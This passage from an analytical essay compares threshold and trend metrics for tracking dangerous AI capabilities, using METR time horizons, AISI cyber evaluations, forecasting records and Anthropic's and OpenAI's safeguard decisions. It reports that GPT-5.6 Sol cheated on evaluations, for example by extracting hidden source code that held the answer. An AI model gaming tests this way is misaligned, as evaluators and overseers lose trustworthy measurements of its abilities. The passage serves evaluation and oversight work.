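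The loss also matters less if a decision depends only on which side of the line the quantity lies. The formula measures how well a signal reveals the exact value of μ. A no in month 6 reveals almost nothing about whether the horizon is 8 hours or 11, but it is good evidence that the horizon is below 32. That may be enough to decide whether today's model needs the safeguards for a 32-hour horizon. It isn't enough to decide when to start building them. Close to the line, the number also helps in deciding whether today's model needs them, because a reading of 60 hours is much stronger evidence of a crossing than a reading of 33.

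Another defence of thresholds is that the full number is useful only to someone who knows how it relates to harm. *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* points out that categories let researchers avoid strong assumptions about that relationship. The review also mentions arguments by van Houwelingen (2014) for grouping when the aim is to predict accurately at very high or low values, which is where dangerous capabilities would be. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, defends cutoffs chosen in advance as a practical compromise when there are few events to learn from. A model with continuous inputs may then need more assumptions than the data can support.

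AI catastrophes are far too rare for anyone to fit a curve of harm against time horizon, which is a fair reason to make decisions with a simple threshold. The measured time horizons are still worth reporting, because readers can use them to track how fast the horizon is growing without knowing the curve of harm.

Discarding detail can help when the detail is unreliable. Fedorov and colleagues consider it reasonable to dichotomize data when the assumed statistical model is very different from the true one. For the invented AI model that had nearly exhausted its test suite, a chart would show a large difference between horizons of 240 and 105 hours, but most of that difference would come from the assumed curve. A signal set at 32 hours would be the same for both.

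## How each responds to a noisy measurement

Earlier versions of the time-horizon example used either perfect measurements or a standard error of 0.3 doublings, but real readings are noisier. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of log₂(55 ÷ 8.5) ≈ 2.7 doublings. If errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval covers 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.7 doublings. The same calculation gives 0.57 doublings for METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max interval of 75 to 350 minutes, and 0.77 for its GPT-5.6 Sol interval of 5 to 40 hours (METR, 2026). With a standard deviation of 0.7, about a third of readings differ from the true value by more than a factor of 1.6.

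### When the first reading crosses the line

In the example, the true horizon reaches the 32-hour threshold at month 12. At month 10 it is half a doubling lower, so a reading needs an error of only 0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.71 standard deviations to set off the alarm. The chance of that is 24%. Every earlier test also had some chance of a false alarm, so the probability that the first alarm comes at test *n* is

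pₙ × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ₋₁)

where *p* is the chance that a given reading is 32 hours or more. The table gives the results if each reading's error is independent of the others. The last column is for a stricter rule that requires two such readings in a row.

| Month | True horizon (hours) | Chance of a reading of 32 or more | First alarm comes now | First alarm, two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
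| 6 or earlier | up to 11.3 | up to 1.6% | 1.8% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 16 | 7.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 22.6 | 24% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| 12 | 32 | 50% | 34.6% | 11.0% |
| 14 | 45.3 | 76% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| 16 | 64 | 92% | 7.6% | 34.5% |
| 18 or later | 90.5 or more | 98% or more | 0.6% | 23.6% |

With the simple rule, the alarm comes before the true crossing in about 31% of cases, on time in 35%, one test late in 26% and more than one test late in 8%. Most of the early alarms are only one test early, when the horizon is already 22.6 hours, and a developer might welcome them. The late alarms are more worrying, because the true horizon is 45 hours by month 14.

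Testing more often makes early alarms more likely. If the developer tested every month, with the same noise in each reading, the chance of an alarm before month 12 would rise from 31% to 64%. Each extra test is another chance for noise to push a reading over the threshold, and because the first crossing triggers the alarm, low readings can't offset a high one.

A noisier measurement also needs a lower alert threshold. With an error of 0.3 doublings, an alert at 16 hours catches a true horizon of 22.6 hours 95% of the time. With an error of 0.7 doublings, the allowance for noise grows from 0.5 doublings to 1.64 × 0.7 ≈ 1.15, so the alert has to be set at about 10 hours to catch the same horizon as often.

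### Waiting for a second reading

Requiring two readings in a row above the threshold before raising the alarm cuts early alarms from 31% to about 2%. But it also delays the median alarm from month 12 to month 16, when the true horizon is 64 hours, twice the threshold. Nearly a quarter of alarms come after month 16.

The developer could lower the level to make up for the delay. Requiring two readings in a row at 16 hours would bring the median back to month 12. About 42% of alarms would then be early, more than with the simple rule at 32 hours, but 24% would be late instead of 34%. Confirmation therefore mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other.

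Testing the same model again straight away would add much less delay than waiting two months for the next model, since a full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, according to METR. Repeating the same tasks would average out the luck in individual runs, but it would not correct for a test suite that happens to suit that model.

### Fitting a line through the readings

A trend metric has an advantage here because old readings help to interpret the new one. If the horizon grows at a steady rate and the errors are independent, a straight line fitted to *n* equally spaced readings on a logarithmic scale gives the current level with a standard error of

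σ × √[(4n − 2) / (n(n + 1))]

where σ is the standard deviation of one reading. With ten readings the square root is 0.59, so the current level is known to within about 0.41 doublings instead of 0.70. Testing monthly over the same 18 months would give 19 readings and reduce the error to about 0.31. More testing improves the fitted line, while it made the first-crossing rule worse.

A developer can also apply a threshold to the line's current value. In the example, at most about 20% of alarms would then come before month 12, compared with 31% for the simple threshold, and the median alarm would still come at month 12. Much of the problem with the simple threshold therefore comes from applying it to one reading at a time.

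The line gets this precision by assuming steady growth. With ten readings, the newest one has a weight of about 35% in the estimate of the current level. If a new model really is a full doubling above the old trend, the fitted line rises by only about a third of a doubling, the same as it would if the high reading were noise. The line is therefore slow to register a sudden leap, which is what many people most want a warning about.

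### Errors that every model shares

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, but METR's are not, because every model attempts the same tasks. In 2025, only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, so any oddity in those tasks could affect the readings for all the leading models at once.

Suppose that half of the variance in each reading comes from errors that all the readings share. The shared part has a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings, and averaging doesn't remove it. With ten readings, the fitted line's error falls only from 0.70 to about 0.57. The two-in-a-row rule would also be less reliable, giving early alarms in about 5% of cases instead of 2%, because the second reading shares part of the error that made the first one high.

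Task lengths are one source of shared error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the differences between human testers moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves too, but the ratio between two models'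 horizons stays the same.

So the error that most distorts a threshold has little effect on a growth rate. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the example's 32-hour alarm by almost five months. The one exception would be if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks. The times on those tasks would then be too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time would be wrong as well. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

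### Control charts

Manufacturers have a similar problem when they check whether a machine has drifted out of adjustment, because parts vary even when it hasn't. Their methods fall between a trend metric and a threshold indicator. All of them can raise an alarm, but some add up evidence from many readings first.

Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in the 1920s. It plots each reading against the normal average and a limit, usually three standard deviations from that average. If only readings above the upper limit count, a process that hasn't changed will give a false alarm about once in 740 readings. If the average rises by one standard deviation, each reading has a 2.3% chance of passing the limit, so the alarm takes about 44 readings on average. Engineers call this wait the average run length.

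In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses until they amount to something. With *z* as the latest reading's distance above the normal average in standard deviations, the running total is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

and the alarm goes off when *S* passes a limit *h*. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the total never falls below zero. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4.77, false alarms are about as rare as with Shewhart's chart, but a rise of one standard deviation takes only about 10 readings to detect.

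An exponentially weighted average, which S. W. Roberts proposed in 1959, gives recent readings more weight without discarding older ones. Each update commonly adds 0.2 times the new reading to 0.8 times the previous average. With these weights, the standard deviation of the average settles at a third of that of a single reading, so a limit set at three standard deviations of the average equals one standard deviation of a single reading. The average detects a rise of that size about as quickly as the cumulative sum does.

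Here are the two methods applied to eight invented readings from a process whose average has risen by about one standard deviation.

| Reading (standard deviations above normal) | Cumulative sum (limit 4.77) | Weighted average (limit 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.80 |
| 1.6 | 4.5 | 0.96 |
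| 1.2 | 5.2 | 1.01 |

Both give an alarm at the eighth reading. Shewhart's chart would have stayed silent throughout, because no reading came near three.

AI capabilities have no normal average to drift away from, so a developer would have to chart each reading's distance from a trend line fitted to earlier models. The main difficulty is that there would be few readings. At one test every two months, a cumulative sum would take about 20 months to detect that models had moved 0.7 doublings above the old trend. In the example, the horizon would have grown 32-fold by then. Shewhart's chart would take more than seven years to detect the same shift. It would detect a leap of three standard deviations, or 2.1 doublings, in two readings on average, slightly fewer than the cumulative sum would need. These methods are far more useful for something a developer can measure daily, provided the same error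 isn't repeated every day.

### Where METR's intervals come from

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the original data. According to METR, each resample draws groups of similar tasks, then tasks within those groups, then individual attempts. Some tasks appear several times in a resample and others not at all. If the horizon varies widely between resamples, it depends heavily on which tasks METR happened to include.

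METR's time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The upper end of the interval is further from the estimate than the lower end because so few tasks are hard enough for the model to fail.

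Longer tasks help reduce the uncertainty in a time-horizon estimate. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR reports that for Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which measures what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, gives a more extreme example. Astra had already mastered ten of the shorter benchmarks. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, cut the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19.

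The intervals don't account for the choice of statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had penalized steep curves and made all the fitted curves too shallow. A shallower curve tends to raise a strong model's 50% horizon, so the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

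METR published the original figure on 20 February and corrected it on 3 March. A threshold indicator set at 14 hours would therefore have switched to yes, and eleven days later the corrected figure would no longer have supported that result. A safety policy needs a rule for corrections, since a company may already have started expensive work on safeguards, or may be tempted to look for errors only after an unwelcome result.

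Other reasonable choices would have changed Opus 4.6's horizon by more than the correction did. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Failures on easy tasks can also raise the horizon. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12, even though it would have performed strictly better, because the fitted curve would have been steeper and would have reached 50% at a shorter task length.

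Accounting for noise in the task lengths might lower the standard estimate by another 25% to 40%, though METR warns against relying on those numbers. Most of METR's alternatives to the standard estimate give the strongest models shorter 50% horizons, which suggests that published estimates near the top of the task suite tend to be too high. But ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

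### One model, three readings

The largest discrepancy came from deciding what counts as a success. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. Cheating here means exploiting flaws in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

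| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A 32-hour threshold would not be crossed under the usual rule but would be crossed under either of the others. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates is more than 4.5 doublings, over six times the standard deviation in the example. Rerunning the tests wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is over the scoring rule. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so it is not the neutral compromise it may seem.

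Evaluators could reasonably use different rules for different dangers. Finding a hidden answer doesn't show that a model can do days of software engineering, but it is some evidence that the model can find and exploit weaknesses, which matters for cyberattacks. Evaluators should choose the rule before they test the model.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond other leading models. This is a sensible use of a trend, because one strange measurement is weaker evidence when years of earlier results suggest otherwise. The same reasoning would make evaluators slow to believe the first measurement of a real leap in capability.

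Reviewers can't easily avoid judgements of this kind. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes. These tasks have the greatest influence on the strongest models' horizons.

### How noise gets into a trend

The newest point on a chart is the most influential and usually the least certain. Suppose the true doubling time is four months and a developer has only four readings, taken two months apart. If the first three are exact and the last is one standard deviation too high, the fitted doubling time is 2.8 months. With ten readings, the same error in the last one gives 3.7 months. A reader who joins the last two points by eye will exaggerate the change more than the fit does.

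METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm on social media. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the model was not far off the trend on the ECI, a broader measure. Checking a second index is a good response to a surprising result, because indexes built from different tasks have different errors. But it can't settle the matter if one index covers the dangerous ability and the other mostly covers something else.

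METR's trend is clear over several years, but over shorter periods noise can hide even a well-known improvement. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, overlap substantially, although the later model was plainly more capable.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the start date. The original estimate of about seven months covered models from 2019 onwards. Starting in 2023 gives about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth of about tenfold a year (a doubling time of roughly 110 days), compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Progress may really have sped up, but someone who looks at the chart before choosing the start date can make almost any bend look sharper. Fixing the start date in advance, or publishing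 the result for every reasonable start date, would make this harder.

Later rescoring can also change the rate if it affects some models more than others. In the ten-reading example, lowering the last two readings by 20% lengthens the fitted doubling time from 4 months to about 4.3. This is a small change compared with the effect on a threshold indicator, where a 20% correction would put a model that had only just crossed the threshold back below it. Anyone with the old and new series can also see which readings changed.

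## What each reveals about the speed of approach

A developer that needs six months to build a safeguard has to know how soon its models will reach the threshold. In month 8 of the time-horizon example, an indicator set at 32 hours is still negative, as it was in month 0. A negative result is compatible with a crossing next month, in three years or never. With perfect measurements, the first positive result would date the crossing to within one testing interval, but it would come too late for the developer to start building the safeguard.

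A series of readings gives a distance and a rate, and together these give a date:

months until the crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

In month 8 the true horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, so it reaches the 32-hour threshold 4 × log₂(32 ÷ 16) = 4 months later, in month 12. The formula assumes that the doubling time stays the same after month 8. If so, the date isn't very sensitive to the choice of threshold. Someone who thinks the danger starts at 64 hours instead of 32 would expect it only four months later.

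### How precise the date is

The developer has only noisy readings, so it has to fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale and extend it to 32 hours. The standard error of the projected date, in months, is roughly

(σ ÷ b) × √[1/n + (T − t̄)² ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

where σ is the standard deviation of one reading (0.7 doublings), *b* is the growth per month (0.25 doublings), *n* is the number of readings, *tᵢ* are the months in which the developer took them, *t̄* is the average of those months, and *T* is the projected month of crossing.

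For the five readings in months 0 to 8, the square root is 1.34 and the standard error is 3.8 months. The developer can expect the crossing in month 12, plus or minus about 7 months at 95% confidence. With ten readings, the first taken ten months before the example starts, the margin shrinks to about 4 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the growth rate. If the developer knew that the doubling time was exactly four months, the margin with five readings would be only 2.5 months.

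These symmetrical margins are approximate, and with five readings they understate the uncertainty. The statistician Edgar Fieller's more exact method for ratios puts the crossing between month 8 and month 65 with five readings, and between month 9 and month 18 with ten. The five-reading range extends so late because five noisy readings can hardly rule out very slow growth. The early end of that range, which has already arrived, matters more to a developer with a safeguard to build.

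The same readings could also fit a curve that bends upward. Suppose the doubling time shrinks from 6.7 months in month 0 to 2.9 months in month 8, while the horizon still goes from 4 hours to 16. Over those eight months, this curve stays within 0.2 doublings of the straight line, a gap far too small to notice when readings have errors of 0.7. The choice of curve matters much more for distant thresholds. The bending curve reaches 32 hours in month 10 or 11, slightly before the straight line does, but it reaches 167 hours, the level Kwa and colleagues chose to forecast, about six months before the straight line does.

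Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and scoring its predictions for the following six months. On three of four metrics, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. However, several upward-bending curves did about as well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* makes a similar argument about the time horizon alone.

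### METR's doubling times

METR's growth rate depends on both the start date and the tasks the models attempt. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives rates for three starting years, on both the original tasks and the enlarged suite of January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks and 320 minutes on the enlarged suite. The table uses those readings and the formula above to project when the leading model would reach a horizon of 32 hours.

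| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | 32 hours reached | Doubling time, new tasks | 32 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | May 2027 | 196 days | April 2027 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | February 2027 | 131 days | October 2026 |
| From 2024 | 109 days | September 2026 | 89 days | July 2026 |

The projections are up to ten months apart, although they start from almost the same reading. The new tasks made the recent trend steeper by lowering the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. (It did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row reuses their old results.)

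Starting the trend earlier averages out more noise, but if the pace has changed, it mixes the old pace with the new. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and METR gives no interval for the period since 2024. Later results have hardly changed the long-run doubling time. Dror Poleg, who keeps a chart of METR's data, puts it at 188 days for the whole series.

Nobody knows for certain which projection for 32 hours was right. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 8 May 2026, included values above and below 32 hours, and METR had logged no later update when Metavert checked on 6 October. If the leading horizon doubles every four months, a five-month-old reading is too low by a factor of about 2.4, so projections should start from the date the reading was taken.

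### AISI's revised cyber estimate

Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7. For a threshold three doublings away, this shortened the projected wait from 24 months to 14.

AISI checked the February estimate by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This was a sensible test of how much the estimate depended on any one past model, but it couldn't show whether the next models would follow the same trend, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did not.

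AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Reaching eight hours would require 4.9 more doublings, which would take until the end of 2028 at the November rate, or until August 2027 at the February rate. But by May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or longer on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish its horizon, but someone relying on either trend would have expected at least another year of warning. AISI cautions that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

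### Forecasters and their results

Forecasters can use more than a fitted line, so their track record is a useful further test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked for the longest 80% time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median answers were 3.4 hours from AI experts, 3.5 from superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

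The experts' answer implied a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's long-run figure and much longer than its recent ones. But some of the error came from slow measurement, since Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and the ability METR measured existed before the survey began. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, starting from 3.1. Many panelists must have expected a slowdown or put little weight on the trend.

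Specialists have also been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher revisits a forecast from 14 January. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th-to-80th-percentile range of 15 to 40. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so more than half of the doublings forecast for the year had already happened. The researcher raised the guess to over 100 hours and no longer saw a solid trend showing that full automation of AI research wouldn't come soon.

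*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that a model from September 2026 has a time horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes when answering without written-out reasoning. The team had projected 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by 2030.

Some errors go the other way. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used Anthropic's capability index to estimate an 80% horizon of about six hours for Claude Mythos Preview, almost twice what METR later measured. He also warned that a single data point should hardly change the best estimate of a trend. These cases show that a projected date needs a wide range in both directions, though they are too few to give a general error rate.

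### The network attack that no model could finish

AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network is the clearest case of a graded score showing progress that a pass/fail score missed. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released over 18 months, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* adds the next model.

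| Model | Tokens per attempt | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Anyone who tracked only complete attacks would have seen none for 18 months, while the average number of steps completed at a fixed budget rose almost sixfold and the best single run completed 22 steps. The first complete attacks came with the next model. The 6 of 10 that Anterola and colleagues cite came from a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. For GPT-5.5, they give 2 of 10, but AISI gives 3 of 10.

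The step counts showed that models were getting closer to completing the attack, but they would have been a poor guide to when one would succeed. A straight line through the two averages at 10 million tokens rises by 0.45 steps a month, so it would take another four years to reach all 32 steps. The first complete attack came after about two months, partly because the evaluators allowed more than 10 million tokens and partly because attempts vary, so a few can finish while the average is still 22.

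Steps also differ in length. The best run before Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps, but those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The model would have looked further from finishing if progress had been measured in expert hours. A developer using a graded score to project a date therefore has to choose both the unit of progress and the curve carefully.

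### Trends in hospital patients

Hospitals have enough emergencies to test whether adding past readings to the current one improves a warning. In *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration on the wards* (2016), Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson studied 269,999 admissions to five hospitals. In 16,452 of these admissions, the patient had a cardiac arrest, moved to intensive care or died. The researchers built models from vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure using 60% of the data, and tested them on the other 40%.

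The study scored each model by its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that leads to deterioration than to one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model using only current vital signs scored 0.74, and adding their trends raised this to 0.78. The gain was real but modest, and current vital signs still provided most of the warning.

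The results depended on how the researchers summarized past readings. Adding the slope of a vital sign raised the AUC by 0.013 on average. Adding its lowest value so far helped almost as much, although it doesn't measure speed. Adding only the change since the previous reading made predictions very slightly worse.

Two neighbouring readings are a similarly poor guide to the speed of approach in the AI example. The true horizon grows by half a doubling between tests, but the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about one doubling. The newer model would therefore appear worse than its predecessor about 31% of the time.

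Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues (2019) screened 7,366 references for *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration* and found only two eligible hospital studies, one of them by Churpek and colleagues. Both studies were retrospective and suggested that trends help, but the reviewers had little certainty in the evidence.

*Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality* (2022) followed 11,331 ward patients at three centres. The score combines several vital signs into one number. The study found a link between patients' scores over their first three days and later deaths, but that doesn't establish how much the trend adds to the latest score. Su, Chiu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Improved inpatient deterioration detection in general wards by using time-series vital signs* that a model using earlier readings detected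 deterioration better. When a new model outperforms an older score, the improvement can come from a better learning method as well as the extra readings.

*Nurses' experiences with continuous vital sign monitoring on the general surgical ward* reports that nurses found preset thresholds a helpful guide, but some struggled to interpret irregular trends that stayed within them. One explained that beginners don't know what a vital-sign trend should look like. Trends in AI capability are even harder to interpret. A hospital can compare a patient's slope with thousands of earlier outcomes, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes that shows which slopes came before them.

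### Breaks and jumps

A trend can change just before the crossing. Suppose the doubling time in the example falls from four months to two right after month 8, so the horizon reaches 32 hours in month 10. Even if the developer knew the old trend exactly, the average reading would be only 0.7 standard deviations above it in month 10, 1.4 in month 12, and 2.1 in month 14, when the horizon is already 128 hours. The threshold indicator does better, with about a 96% chance of giving a yes by month 12, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing that the pace has changed.

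Real breaks in trend have taken longer to recognize. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses models released up to December 2025, dates a break in the ECI to April 2024 and one in METR's series to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts growth in the ECI at about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it.

METR's original 2025 report suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), only six data points supported this, and stronger evidence came with the new estimates in January 2026, about 15 months after the October 2024 break. Over those 15 months, a reader still using the seven-month doubling time would have expected about 2.3 doublings, while a doubling time of 89 days would have produced about five.

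A trend can also slow down. The same post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of spending on computing power. Other evidence suggests acceleration, including the 2026 bend in OpenAI's log-perplexity and METR's estimate, reported by Globaia, that the pace of progress at Anthropic has about doubled. Only if the doubled pace lasts would it halve the time left before any threshold.

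A new method can cause a jump that earlier readings give no sign of. Reasoning models caused one, and the trend in the size of training runs would have given little warning of it. Transformer reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25% during 2025, largely without larger training runs. In the example, one extra doubling between months 8 and 10 would take the horizon from 16 hours to 45. The developer would have projected four months of warning but had less than two.

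An alert threshold at 22.6 hours would not give early warning of that jump, because the model would pass both levels between the same two tests. The developer could catch it sooner by testing more often, including between releases. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview that doubled the number of complete network attacks was a later checkpoint (a version saved later in development) of a model AISI had already tested.

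## Whether a warning leads to a decision

A developer can watch its models approach a dangerous level of capability and still do nothing. The main argument for thresholds is that doing nothing is harder for a developer that has promised in advance to act. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each announced that models had reached, or might have reached, one of their thresholds, so this argument can now be tested against a short record.

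| Date | Model | Threshold | What the company concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's ASL-3 (weapons) | Could not rule it out | Released it with new filters and tighter security |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High (biology and chemistry) | Had no "definitive evidence" | Released it with extra safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High (cybersecurity) | Treated it as High, as a precaution | Released it with cyber safeguards |
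| 7 August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI's Critical (cybersecurity) | Could not rule it out | Paused internal work that fell short of stricter controls |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI's Critical (cybersecurity) | Crossed | Restricted its advanced cyber features and released it two days later |

All four models reached users, and only with Astra did the company conclude that the model had crossed the line.

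### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy at the time matched dangerous capabilities with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of required safeguards. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In one test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, according to Anthropic's safety report on the model. That is a 2.53-fold improvement. Anthropic judged that an improvement of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable, while a fivefold improvement, or a raw gain of 0.8, would add significant risk.

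The result was on the safe side of the lower line, but so close to it that Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. This was reasonable because both averages had a margin of 13 points either way. If the control group had scored 22%, the same 63% would have been a 2.86-fold improvement. The upper line had a worse problem. With a control group at 25%, even perfect plans would be only a fourfold improvement and a gain of 0.75, so the trial could clear a model but could not show that one was dangerous.

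Results on other tests were mixed. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted towards ruling out ASL-3 and a score above 80% counted towards requiring it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor and below Anthropic's threshold of 27. It also beat the average expert on a virology quiz with images, but its predecessor had done so too, so the quiz was no longer of much use.

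Anthropic used a rule about the burden of proof to decide. According to its *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy applies the stronger safeguards both to a model that reaches a threshold and to one that the company hasn't yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky."

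Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons information. It offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around them. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because the weights are a large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them under this limit. Anthropic reserved the right to remove these safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

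### From High to Critical at OpenAI

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* safety report says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of High, but turned on the High safeguards as a precaution. NTI's *Risky Business*, an outside assessment, praised the company for acting before it had proof. OpenAI's *GPT-5* report then gave the same explanation in almost the same words for the next major model. In February 2026, OpenAI extended the High level to cybersecurity in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution.

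Astra was a harder case because a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training, so that staff could interrupt risky actions.

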